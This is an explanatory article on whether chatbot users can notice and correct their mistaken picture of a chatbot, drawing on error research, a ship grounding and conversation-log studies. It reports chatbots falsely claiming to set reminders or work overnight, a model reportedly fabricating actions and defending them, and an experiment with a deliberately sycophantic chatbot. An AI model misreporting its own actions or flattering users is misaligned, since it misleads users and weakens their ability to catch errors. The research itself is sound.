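# Whether users can notice and correct a chatbot they have misread

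## What it means to misread a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Current chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to compose replies. Anyone who uses a chatbot soon forms an idea of what it can do, where its answers come from and how far to trust them, and that idea can be wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied such mistakes since at least the 1980s, at first with machines that could not hold a conversation about themselves. With chatbots, the question is whether users who have the wrong idea can notice and correct it.

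Engineers and psychologists call a user's idea of a system a mental model. Few had defined the term when Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, compared its uses across several fields. They proposed defining it by function, as whatever enables a person to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. By this definition, a mental model need not be accurate or even detailed. In *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction*, Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2025) asked 63 people what they expected of chatbots, then had each person try one of three chatbots that answered questions about reimbursement for business travel. The expectations contradicted one another, and how well they matched the system affected whether people found their answers.

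A user misreads a chatbot when their mental model of it is wrong in a way that changes how they interpret its replies or act on them. The mismatch is the gap between that model and the chatbot's real behaviour. A user who thinks the company's servers are in Texas when they are in Iowa is mistaken about the chatbot but has not misread it, because the mistake doesn't change how they interpret its replies or act on them.

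### Misreading, false belief, overreliance and error

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a medicine is safe with alcohol and believes its wrong answer. They are mistaken about the medicine, and they may also be mistaken about the chatbot. For instance, they may think it consulted a current medical database when it composed the answer from patterns in its training text. Only this second mistake is a misreading of the chatbot. A pharmacist can quickly correct the first mistake without correcting the second, so the person may still misread the chatbot when they ask their next question.

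Overreliance means accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong. It is a behavior, not a belief, so it can occur without a misreading. For example, a tired student may know that the chatbot makes mistakes and still hand in its wrong answer without checking it.

Misreading a chatbot is also different from the chatbot making an error, as two cases from a study of real conversations show. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. This chatbot could not open web pages, run programs or recall earlier sessions. The researchers found 450 conversations with a message that presupposed an ability it lacked.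 Two users each pointed it to an online dataset and asked for a program to analyse the data. It could not open either dataset, so it guessed the column names. It guessed correctly for the passenger list of the Titanic, a widely used dataset that was presumably in the model's training data. It guessed wrongly for a more obscure weather dataset, and when the program crashed, it advised the user to make sure that the data had loaded correctly. If both users believed that the chatbot had looked at the file, they misread it in the same way, but only one of them ran into an error.

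Users can also misread a chatbot when nothing is trying to deceive them. *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) borrows the scholar Natale's term "banal deception" for false beliefs that arise from the setting in which people meet a technology, without any intent on the machine's part. People rely on mental shortcuts and treat what they hear as true until something seems off, and a fluent reply gives them little reason to doubt it.

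Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States about misleading replies. Participants most often reported oversimplified answers (53.64%), followed by outdated information (42.27%). An outdated answer misleads users about the world, and also about the chatbot if they assume it has just looked the answer up. In interviews with twelve of the participants, some described ChatGPT in ways that would support this mistake. Several called it a tool that scrapes or mines data from the internet, and one, a chef, thought its information came only from what users typed in. The percentages don't measure how common misleading replies are, because the researchers admitted only people who had already encountered some. The survey also leaves out users who received misleading replies and never noticed, although they matter most to the question of correction.

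### The two gulfs

The standard account of how people get confused by machines comes from Norman's *Cognitive Engineering* (1986). A machine's controls and states do not resemble a person's goals, and Norman described two gaps between them. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between the machine's state and the person's understanding of it. To cross the second gulf, a person has to perceive what the machine displays, interpret it, and compare that interpretation with the original goal.

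Norman's own refrigerator illustrates both. It had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", and the labels suggested that each one set the temperature of its own compartment. In practice the controls affected each other. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism, and that the second control divided the cold air between the compartments. According to the instruction plate, owners should allow 24 hours after each change. By the time the result was clear, an owner might have forgotten what the change was, and Norman thought it almost impossible to work out the controls under these conditions.

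The owner got the wrong picture of the refrigerator from its labels. Norman argues more generally that users never see the designer's idea of a system. They build their own from what he calls the system image, which is everything they meet, including knobs, displays, manuals, error messages and any text the machine puts out. A refrigerator's labels stay the same, but a large part of a chatbot's system image consists of replies that it composes afresh each time and that can include false statements about the product itself. Users perceive such a statement without difficulty but misinterpret it, for example by taking "I have read the page you linked" as a record of something the chatbot did.

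Correction therefore depends mainly on whether users can bridge the gulf of evaluation. People stuck at the gulf of execution usually know it, because the thing they want is not happening, but people who have misjudged the outcome see a finished task and no reason to correct anything, however skilled they are at writing requests. Sato (2026) argues in *Repair as Representational Work* that research on AI-assisted programming has concentrated on how to write successful prompts and has given evaluation much less attention. Sato collected eighteen public accounts, including one by a beginner who rebuilt her application three times because she could not read the generated code well enough to see what had broken. Her difficulty is a clear instance of the gulf of evaluation, since she could ask for changes freely but could not tell what she had received. The accounts are people's own recollections,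 and Sato offers the pattern drawn from them as a candidate for further study.

### What people misread

Misreadings differ in what the user is wrong about.

- Capability: the user thinks that the chatbot can do something it cannot, or the other way round. One WildChat user asked for help with a forecasting library and wrote "look at this website" to a chatbot with no access to the web.
- Memory: the user is wrong about what the chatbot retains. Another began a new session with "i have code that you and i were working on earlier", although nothing from the earlier session had carried over.
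- Confidence: the user takes a firm tone or an exact figure as a sign that the answer is well founded. In one homework-style exchange the chatbot put the effective temperature of the Earth at 0.6002 kelvin, close to absolute zero, where the usual calculation gives about 255. The user went straight on to the next problem.
- Agreement: the user takes approval as a judgement on the merits. Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan and reads "this is a strong plan" as an assessor's verdict has misread it if a weak plan would have earned the same praise. Researchers call this tendency to agree or validate regardless of merit sycophancy.
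- Reports about itself: the user takes the chatbot's account of its own actions as a record of them. Asked to remind a user about a phone call in two days, the WildChat chatbot replied that it had set a reminder for 2 p.m. It had no means of setting one. A writer at Tom's Guide, in *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, got a similar reply from ChatGPT's voice mode about a ten-minute timer.
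- Nature: the user is wrong about what kind of thing is answering. A user who reads "I missed you" as proof that the chatbot is sentient and felt something between conversations has misread it, because a model trained on human writing can produce that sentence whether or not it feels anything. Zhan and colleagues trace such readings to people's readiness to see human traits in things that talk.

One exchange can involve several of these. The reminder, for example, combines a mistake about capability with misplaced trust in the chatbot's report.

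The evidence for these misconceptions is uneven. O'Brien and colleagues counted 221 conversations that presupposed access to the internet and only 8 that presupposed memory of an earlier session, but they deliberately looked only for misconceptions that leave clear traces in a log. Pasting in a link leaves such a trace, but a user who is too impressed by a confident tone may leave none. The researchers acknowledge that even a pasted link is indirect evidence, because some people make impossible requests on purpose to see what the chatbot will do. The user with the freezing Earth may also have spotted the error and not bothered to mention it.

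### The four steps of correction

A user has to take four steps to get from a misreading to a better picture of the chatbot: noticing that something is wrong, locating the cause, correcting it, and verifying that the correction worked. Correcting means first changing one's picture of the chatbot and then changing what one does with it. The steps can happen out of order. For example, someone may read in a newspaper that a product lacks a certain function and only then realise what went wrong last month. Norman likewise noted that people skip and repeat his stages of action. He also observed that evaluation includes asking whether the original diagnosis was right, so verification is a separate step here.

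Users' ability to notice and correct a misreading can be formal or effective. They have the formal ability if they can ask the chatbot, check elsewhere, restart the conversation or leave. They have the effective ability if they would in fact do these things, and succeed, when they already misread the chatbot. Nearly everyone has the formal ability. Of the twelve people Zhan and colleagues interviewed, only a solicitor described checking almost every reply in detail, and even he admitted that on unfamiliar subjects he would take the answer "as the truth". Another interviewee, a university lecturer, began checking only after she had caught a first mistake. In the survey, whose participants all knew from experience that ChatGPT's replies could mislead, 8.64% always verified them.

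Users must complete all four steps to fully correct a misreading, so the share who succeed shrinks quickly. If a hypothetical 80% of the users who reached each step completed it, only 41% would complete all four.

### Working overnight

A user pastes 300 survey comments into a chatbot, asks it to sort them by theme overnight, and goes to bed after it replies that the finished table will be ready in the morning. The chatbot runs only while it is producing a reply, so it does no further work until she writes again. TechRadar's *I can't actually keep working on a long manual task like this* describes this limit in ChatGPT, which repeatedly implied that it could work in the background, although it could do so only in a separate setting called Agent mode.

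In the morning there is no table, but she may not notice her mistake, because the table would also be missing if the work were running late. She asks how much longer it will take, and the chatbot gives her a time. A user in the forum thread *ChatGPT can’t give me a timeframe properly* reported that the chatbot had once estimated 30 to 45 seconds, still put the remaining time at under a minute three hours later, and had very little to show after two days. In another thread, *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a user with memory difficulties wrote that it could be weeks before they realised that promised work had never arrived. Both posts are anonymous and unconfirmed, but they fit what Norman wrote about delay, except that a chatbot, unlike his refrigerator, also gives progress reports.

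Even if she concludes that something is wrong, she still has to find the cause. She could plausibly think that the comments were too long, the connection dropped, she closed the browser, or she worded the request badly. Each explanation suggests a remedy, and each remedy would waste a second night. The right explanation is that the chatbot does no work between messages. This is hard to think of while she still misreads the chatbot, because the other explanations all assume that the work had started.

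To correct the misreading, she has to give up the assumption that the chatbot keeps working between replies. An apology from the chatbot and a promise to have the table ready tomorrow would not change that assumption. Once she understands that the chatbot works only while it replies, she can have it sort the comments in batches while she waits, or move the job to a product that does run long tasks.

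If she leaves another task overnight and writes "is it done?" in the morning, the chatbot may produce the table on the spot and present it as the night's work, which would seem to confirm her earlier belief. For an independent check, meaning evidence that does not come through the same conversation, she has to look for the table before she writes anything or consult the product's documentation. The chatbot's own account is poor evidence. According to a technical report quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model frequently made up actions it claimed to have taken and defended those claims when users challenged them.

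She was formally able to do any of this the whole time. She could have opened the documentation with one click on the first evening, but she had no reason to while she believed the work was under way.

What she learns about her chatbot may also not apply to other products, or to the same product after an update. She was wrong to believe that her chatbot could work overnight, but some other products can. OpenAI offers developers a background mode in which its models continue long tasks while the developer's program checks back for the result. The chat application described in Microsoft's *Background Chat* finishes a long request after the user has left the page and can send a notification when the answer is ready. Updates can also change what a single product does. O'Brien and colleagues point out that GPT-4 received a tool for running Python code in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers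 and later by default, so whether a user was right to expect it to run code depended on the date and the subscription. Norman noted in the 1983 collection *Mental Models* that people confuse similar devices and forget the details of systems they have not used for a while. Someone who uses two chatbots and has been away from one of them for a few months could do both. And if the user's own chatbot later gains the ability to work overnight, she will keep giving it comments in batches unnecessarily because she had established that it couldn't.

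## How people detect and recover from errors with other systems

The user who left her survey comments overnight typed what she meant to type, but her request failed because she was wrong about what the chatbot would do with it. Psychologists call this a mistake, meaning that the person does what they intended but the intention was wrong, often because they misunderstood the situation. In a slip, the intention is right and the action goes wrong, as when a pilot means to enter 8,000 feet and enters 3,000. Norman drew this distinction in the early 1980s, and the psychologist James Reason built a general account of error on it. His later chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes a slip as a deviation from the current intention and a mistake as a deviation from an appropriate route towards the goal. Someone who acts on a misreading of a chatbot makes a mistake in this sense,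 so the older research on how people catch their mistakes applies to them.

### Why slips are easier to catch

Suppose a user means to upload this year's budget but attaches last year's. The summary is full of old figures, so the user notices that something is wrong. Another user uploads the right file and expects the chatbot to open the spreadsheets linked in it too. The summary may look just as they expected even if the chatbot didn't open them, because it could have written the same summary from the file alone.

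*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviews research on how people notice errors. According to the psychologist Abigail Sellen, people can notice an error from its outcome only if they expect a particular outcome, can observe the real one, pay enough attention to it, and compare the two. This comparison tends to reveal slips but can miss mistakes, because the expectation behind a mistake comes from the same wrong understanding as the action.

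In 1984, Carl Martin Allwood had sixteen people think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. As Alexander reports, they caught 87% of their errors in carrying out a step but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method. Routine checks, which people made without having noticed anything odd, exposed 2% of the execution errors and 5% of the method errors. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), people caught 25 of their 56 errors, most commonly by noticing that a calculation had produced an extreme value. The user whose chatbot gave the Earth's temperature as 0.6002 kelvin would have needed to know roughly what temperature to expect to notice that the value was extreme.

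Other results are less clear-cut. Antonio Rizzo and colleagues (1987) had sixteen people use a computer database under two conditions with different search tasks. The participants made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097 of them. The researchers divided mistakes into rule-based ones, in which a person applies a familiar solution that doesn't fit the case, and knowledge-based ones, in which a person faces a new problem with an incomplete understanding of it. The table gives Alexander's summary of the results, with the first condition before the slash and the second after it.

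| How people caught the error | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden realisation | 72% / 82% | 42% / 82% | 15% / 29% |
| A result looked suspicious | 4% / 4% | 35% / 10% | 57% / 37% |
| Routine check | 7% / 5% | 9% / 3% | 10% / 2% |
| Never caught | 16% / 5% | 14% / 6% | 18% / 32% |

People missed slips and knowledge-based mistakes at nearly the same rate in the first condition, but in the second they missed a far larger share of knowledge-based mistakes than of slips. In both conditions, they usually noticed slips on their own, but most often caught knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked strange. Someone who misreads a chatbot is making a knowledge-based mistake, and depends on the reply looking wrong to notice it.

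Sellen also studied errors outside the laboratory by having 75 people report the errors they made during the day and how they discovered them. Her paper *Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study. According to Alexander's summary, people noticed 39.5% of all reported errors from the outcome and 11.2% from the action itself. In 7.6% of cases something in the world blocked the action, and in 15.6% another person had to step in. Most of the rest were lapses, such as forgetting to do something, which Sellen treated separately.

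A diary can only contain errors that its writer eventually noticed. Barker (1962) avoided this problem in a hospital by having an observer watch nine nurses give out medication. The observer recorded 93 errors, none of which the nurses noticed. That extrapolates to about 51,000 errors a year, compared with the 36 that staff had reported. The errors were hard to see partly because nurses updated patients' records from medication cards without rechecking the cards against the doctor's original orders, so an error on a card could spread. Also, when a patient did badly on the wrong medication, staff could blame the illness.

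### Fixation and fresh eyes

People who have made a mistake usually get more chances to notice it. They commit a fixation error when they don't revise their assessment as contrary evidence arrives. In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents*, 63% of participants made fixation errors during simulated emergencies. Those who gathered more information during a simulated severe allergic reaction diagnosed it correctly more often and made fewer treatment errors.

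Fixated people often still look at the evidence, but settle for the part that agrees with them. Van Eekhout and Rouse (1981) gave 36 marine engineering officers faults to deal with in a simulated supertanker control room. The officers made 86 errors, and in about a quarter of these they misidentified the fault. Alexander takes the study to support the idea that operators miss errors when what they see partly matches what they expected, because they find enough evidence to confirm their view and finish the task without looking for evidence against it.

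In 1984 the psychologist David Woods reported on nuclear-plant crews in simulated emergencies. Crews caught many of their own errors in carrying out actions but had great difficulty recovering from a wrong diagnosis by themselves. It helped when someone who had not taken part in the original assessment arrived and took a fresh look at the plant.

People outside the cockpit also caught many of the errors pilots made. Alexander analysed 245 reports that airline pilots filed with a confidential US safety database. Where she could tell who caught the error, it was an air traffic controller in 118 cases, the pilot who made it in 54, the other pilot in 42, and other ground staff in 10. The controllers' advantage is clearest when a pilot has misheard an instruction. The pilot flies to the altitude he believes the controller assigned, so his instruments show what he expects. The controller knows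 which altitude she assigned and can see that the aircraft is at a different one.

In these reports, pilots caught 14.0% of their own slips and 18.9% of their own mistakes, a difference that was not statistically significant. They caught half of their knowledge-based errors, but there were only 24 of these. Alexander points out that the database is a poor source on slips that pilots catch easily, because a pilot who corrects a slip within seconds has nothing to report. The reports are better evidence of who catches an error when the person who made it does not.

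People using a chatbot alone have no co-pilot or controller, but they can get advice from an outsider. In one account in Sato's collection, a journalist with no programming background changed how she tried to fix her software only after her partner told her she was going about it the wrong way. The advice also has to be usable, because it can help someone locate a problem and still leave them unable to correct it. In another account, a reviewer made two suggestions. The author carried out the one that could go straight into an instruction and abandoned the one that first required their own judgement.

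### Mode errors and automation surprise

Many machines have modes, meaning settings in which the same action has different effects. A person makes a mode error when they act as if the machine were in one mode but it is in another, such as when they type a password without realizing caps lock is on. They press the right keys for the mode they have in mind, so the best protection is to show the current mode where they are looking.

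Cockpit automation made this harder because it could change modes without a command from the pilot. Nadine Sarter and Woods studied pilots on such aircraft and described "automation surprises", in which the automation does something its operators did not expect or fails to do something they were counting on. Two of Alexander's incidents fit the description. One captain planned to raise the nose when he heard the automatic voice call out 30 and 20 feet before touchdown. He did not know that the system skips these calls when the aircraft descends too fast, and he landed very hard. Another captain broke off a landing below 100 feet without knowing that the automatic thrust control would disconnect in that situation. The engines stayed at full power as he levelled off, and the aircraft went too fast.

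Alexander expected more mistakes and more omissions on highly automated aircraft than on conventional ones. She found no significant difference in the mix of errors, although the pilot who was not flying made more errors on the automated aircraft (33, compared with 10 on conventional aircraft). Her reports give concrete cases of automation surprise but do not show that automation shifted pilots' errors towards mistakes.

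Chatbots also have modes, and a request for overnight work looks the same in ChatGPT's ordinary chat as in its Agent mode. Like the captain waiting for the voice, a user who hears nothing may conclude that it is too early to expect a result.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes hour by hour how experienced people continued to misunderstand a machine.

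The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at about noon the day before. An autopilot kept it on a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable disconnected. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading. These estimates did not account for the wind and sea, which slowly pushed the ship west of its track.

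The receiver signaled the change. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on its small screen showed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL", meaning it had no valid satellite position. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its switch for an external alarm. The receiver also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, because the designers assumed that a receiver without satellites would send blank or frozen positions. The map on the main console continued to show the ship on its track.

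The NTSB says the crew failed to detect the problem for more than 34 hours, though by its own timeline about 33 and a half hours passed between the first loss of signal and the grounding. The officers knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant and had seen both before. Every hour they copied coordinates from the receiver, apparently without paying attention to the letters on the same screen. The crew noticed the letters immediately after the ship hit the shoal.

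Earlier failures had misled the officers about what a failure looked like. When the satellite signal was poor on previous voyages, the map jumped around and a loud alarm usually sounded. The officers came to rely on that alarm. It compared the receiver's position with a dead-reckoning position calculated by the autopilot, and sounded if the two were more than 200 metres apart. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and heading instruments, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm stayed silent.

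As a safeguard, the captain required the officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that fed the electronic map. The two therefore agreed however far the ship had drifted, and when the captain came to the bridge and compared them, he found nothing wrong.

The officers could have checked the GPS against an independent system the whole time. The ship carried a Loran-C receiver, which calculates positions from radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB still concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking, because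 regular comparisons should have exposed the error. It suggested that after three and a half years of reliable service, they may have come to think a second source was unnecessary.

On the last evening, the crew also had evidence from outside the navigation system. The chief officer expected a buoy marking the entrance to the shipping lane, and a target appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. He couldn't see what it was in the glare of the setting sun, but he accepted it as the buoy. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the expected one, that marked a wreck. By coincidence, the result of a mistake matched what he expected.

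After he went off duty, the evidence fitted less well. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not reflected off the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. This is a typical case of fixation, in which he explained away the missing buoy and relied on the map to settle any remaining doubt.

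The captain visited the bridge twice during this last watch, but each time he looked at the same map and chart as everyone else, and nobody told him about the lights. A newcomer who sees only the information that misled everyone else has little chance of correcting them. The captain discovered the error only after the ship swerved unexpectedly and he ran to the bridge. He turned on the second radar at a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

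The depth alarm might have given the crew as much as 40 minutes' warning, but it was still set to zero, the setting they normally used in port to keep it from sounding constantly.

### Testing the design rules on a chatbot

*Perspectives on Human Error* observes that accident investigations in fields from aviation to medicine often stop once they reach the person closest to the failure. The NTSB criticised the officers severely but also blamed the design of the equipment. It recommended automatic comparison between independent sources of position and alarms that continue until someone silences them. It also concluded that critical equipment status should be visible from the main console. Norman and the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen similarly advised designers of ordinary software to show the system's state, provide prompt feedback, let people undo their actions, and explain errors in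 plain language.

Showing the system's state also works well for chatbots wherever the surrounding software has a record of it. A chat application can show whether a task is running, whether the model searched the web, and which files it opened. A "No task is running" message would have ended the overnight wait on the first evening. As the Royal Majesty case shows, the indicator must be where the user is already looking, which in a chat is usually the reply itself, and it must come from the software's record of events rather than the chatbot's own account. The application usually has no record of whether an answer is true, so it cannot show that in the same way. The GPS receiver could detect the loss of its satellites, but a chatbot composing an answer from training data has no comparable signal that reliably separates true sentences from false ones. Designers have tried to fill this gap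 with confidence cues.

Comparing independent sources also carries over to chatbots. A user can run generated code against tests written beforehand, or compare a summary with the original document. A second reply from the same chatbot is weaker evidence, because whatever produced the first error may produce it again. The ship's two positions had the same weakness, since both came from the same instruments. The older experiments also suggest that offering a check is not enough. Allwood's participants caught very few errors through routine checks, while Alexander's crews caught 120 errors themselves, 37 of them through routine checks. The two settings differ in many ways, but airline procedures require pilots to check at set points in a flight, and a chatbot user usually has to think of checking.

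Quick feedback helps when it concerns the outcome. A chatbot replies within seconds, which avoids the delay that made Norman's refrigerator confusing, but the reply is only feedback on the request. A user who asked for a program can run it and quickly find out whether it works. For a user who asked for advice on a contract, the outcome may come years later or never. Users can create some feedback by deciding in advance what a good result must contain. The designer Peldi Guilizzoni, also in Sato's collection, made six written requests without getting the screen layout he wanted, then attached a sketch and got a satisfactory result within two more attempts. Sato calls such material checkable because anyone can compare the output with it without needing another standard, but it helps only people who can already say what the result should look like.

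Undo is easy to provide in a chat, where users can often edit an earlier message, ask for another reply or start again. But undo removes the effects of an action without changing the user's beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks that the chatbot read a web page can delete the conversation and make the same request in a new one. Undo also helps only if the user notices a problem. Alexander makes this point about the temporary backup copies that some word processors keep, which are useful only to a person who realises that a file is gone. By the time a chatbot user notices an error, they may already have used the advice outside the chat, in a letter they sent or a decision they made.

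Software can show an error message only for a failure it can detect. It can detect a dropped connection or a file that is too large, and the old advice still applies to those messages, which should name the problem and suggest what to do next. It cannot detect most misreadings. In one of Alexander's incidents, a first officer tried to enter a restriction into the flight computer, which rejected it. After another attempt, he discovered that he was using the wrong mode. The rejection exposed his error because the computer accepted only certain entries in each mode. A chatbot accepts almost any sentence. When a user asks one without web access to summarise a page, it may decline, but it may also write a plausible summary from the words in the address. No error message appears in that case, because the program only has to receive a message and produce a reply to run correctly.

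## Why users often see no sign that something is wrong

When the software shows no error message, users have to judge from the reply whether something went wrong. Conversation logs show roughly how often users let a failure pass without comment. In experiments, researchers can also ask participants what they noticed, which they can't do with logs alone.

### Failures that pass without comment

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the collection that O'Brien and colleagues used. They call a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, complaining or repeating the request, and invisible if the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In a mixed conversation, the user reacted to one problem but not to another.

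Three AI models first tagged each turn with signals such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI", choosing from 50 signals about the chatbot and 13 about the user. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then labelled whether the conversation contained a failure and of what kind, using only a short report of the tags. To test the method, Potts and Sudhof compared its labels on 10,000 conversations with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The labels matched in 94% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means complete agreement. When the two models worked from the raw transcripts instead, their labels matched in 86% of cases and kappa fell to 0.62.

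The higher figures are less reassuring than they look because both models worked from the same report, so they would tend to reach the same verdict even where the tags were wrong. The tagging was less consistent, with kappa just under 0.5 for factual errors and false confidence. The comparison is also between two AI models, which can misread what a user wanted in the same way. The labels are better evidence of broad patterns than of exact percentages.

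Opus found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations (63%). The failures were invisible in 79% of these conversations, visible in 12% and mixed in 9%, or about 49%, 8% and 6% of all conversations.

Three types of invisible failure were each more common than all visible failures together. The most common was the "walkaway", in which the user stops replying before the request is resolved. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot plausibly answers a question other than the one the user meant, and neither side mentions it. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Chatbots often supported such answers with real-sounding sources and very specific details. The homework exchange about the Earth's temperature would be a confidence trap if the user believed the figure. Rarer types include conversations that drift away from the original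 goal, chatbots that repeat themselves despite corrections, and contradictions that the chatbot never acknowledges. One conversation can fall under several types.

Among the ten most common conversation subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can test the result. Silent mismatches were most strongly associated with creative writing, where a story can miss the author's intention without containing an obvious error.

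The 79% figure depends heavily on how short these conversations were. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote only one message. A user who writes nothing after the reply cannot correct it or complain about it, so a failure in such a conversation will almost always count as invisible. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. This is a better estimate of how often people let a failure pass while they were still talking to the chatbot, although these users also wrote nothing after the last reply.

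To see whether models newer than those in WildChat do better, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the messages from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible.

The test is informative only about the drop in failures. It cannot show whether users notice the failures of newer models, because the people who wrote the messages never saw the new replies. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that it covers only single exchanges, leaves out the applications built around the models, and does not account for changes in how people use chatbots. The measured failure rate may also be too low. Opus judged the replies of much weaker models in the original analysis, but in this test it judged its own replies and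 those of models close to its level, and it could easily miss an error that it would make itself.

### What silence can mean

Users who say nothing about a bad answer may still have noticed the error. They may correct it themselves, decide that it doesn't matter, or take the question to a search engine. Potts and Sudhof count a failure as invisible whether the user missed it or caught it and did not react. They suggest that the walkaway is so common because failures lead users to abandon the conversation, but a user who leaves because the answer is useless has noticed the failure.

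The share of failures that users missed could therefore be well below 79%, and it is impossible to tell how far below from logs alone. In some confidence traps, the user goes on to build on the wrong answer. This is stronger evidence that they missed the error, because someone who had spotted it would be unlikely to continue that way. Overt reactions are also ambiguous, since a user who repeats a request has noticed that the reply was wrong but may still believe that the chatbot can do what they asked.

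### Debugging with a chatbot that agrees

To study a problem that users often don't notice, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave people a chatbot that the researchers knew to be misleading and interviewed them afterwards. The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each had two programs to repair, with four planted errors in each. One program trained a model to predict who had a high income, and the other trained one to judge the quality of wine. For each program, participants wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it with a chatbot's help. They all used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order.

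Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate language model, which had the solutions, inferred the participant's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot in use. The less sycophantic chatbot received no further instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions. The other had instructions to support the user's beliefs. One participant asked it about a problem that the program did not have, and it agreed that the problem existed and supplied irrelevant code. The participant, who later said "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," spent several exchanges trying to get that code to run.

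The researchers scored the repaired programs from 0%, for the original program's performance, to 100%, for that of a program with every planted error fixed. The average was 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one, and the 5% was not statistically distinguishable from no improvement.

Bo and colleagues also report that overreliance took up 47.4% of working time with the more sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the less sycophantic one, although the paper's opening illustration calls these figures shares of interactions. The researchers divided each session into stretches of work on one goal. They counted a stretch as overreliance if the participant asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed the misconception, and the participant acted on the reply inappropriately. A chatbot that seldom confirms misconceptions gives people few chances to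 overrely in this sense, so the gap does not mean that participants were more careful with the less sycophantic one. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally often. They showed little ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and they did better with the less sycophantic chatbot because its advice was better.

Before and after each session, participants rated twelve statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Only the less sycophantic chatbot significantly moved ratings that had started out wrong towards the right answer. The number of statements participants got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the difference was mainly in how confident participants were in their right and wrong beliefs. This difference was smaller among people who used chatbots often.

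The quiz measured what participants believed about the program. The researchers used a questionnaire and the interviews to learn what participants thought of the chatbots. Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the chatbots, although 24 people are too few to rule out a small difference. Participants rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher on three of the eight questionnaire items, saying that it had helped them more to consider alternative ideas, that they had been more engaged, and that their model had improved more.

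Many participants sensed that one session went better than the other, but some wrongly blamed themselves for the worse one. One participant believed they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their questions were uninformed. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions.

In the interviews, 17 of the 24 participants (71%) described no difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. The paper's summary says that this group detected no differences, but that is true of only 12 people. The other five noticed differences in things such as tone, formatting or the depth of the explanations. The remaining seven participants noticed the sycophancy, describing one chatbot as more agreeable, more inclined to reinforce their ideas, or offering few alternatives.

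Past experience with overly agreeable chatbots did not help participants much in recognising one. When the interviewers raised the subject, twelve participants described encountering such chatbots in everyday use, but only four of them were among the seven who had recognised the sycophancy in the experiment. Frequent chatbot users were no more likely to recognise it than others.

Users who misunderstand the task can also mistake the better chatbot for the faulty one. One participant was sure that the income model was not overfitting (learning the training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones). The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that the model was overfitting. The participant ignored its suggested fixes and later gave it a low rating for reliability.

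The two chatbots probably differed more than the ones people ordinarily use. Bo and colleagues note that the list of misconceptions made the less sycophantic chatbot unusually corrective. They also encouraged participants to start with their own hypotheses, which gave the more sycophantic one something to agree with. But participants used each chatbot for only about 15 minutes, and more of them might have noticed with longer use.

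### Advice that sounds objective

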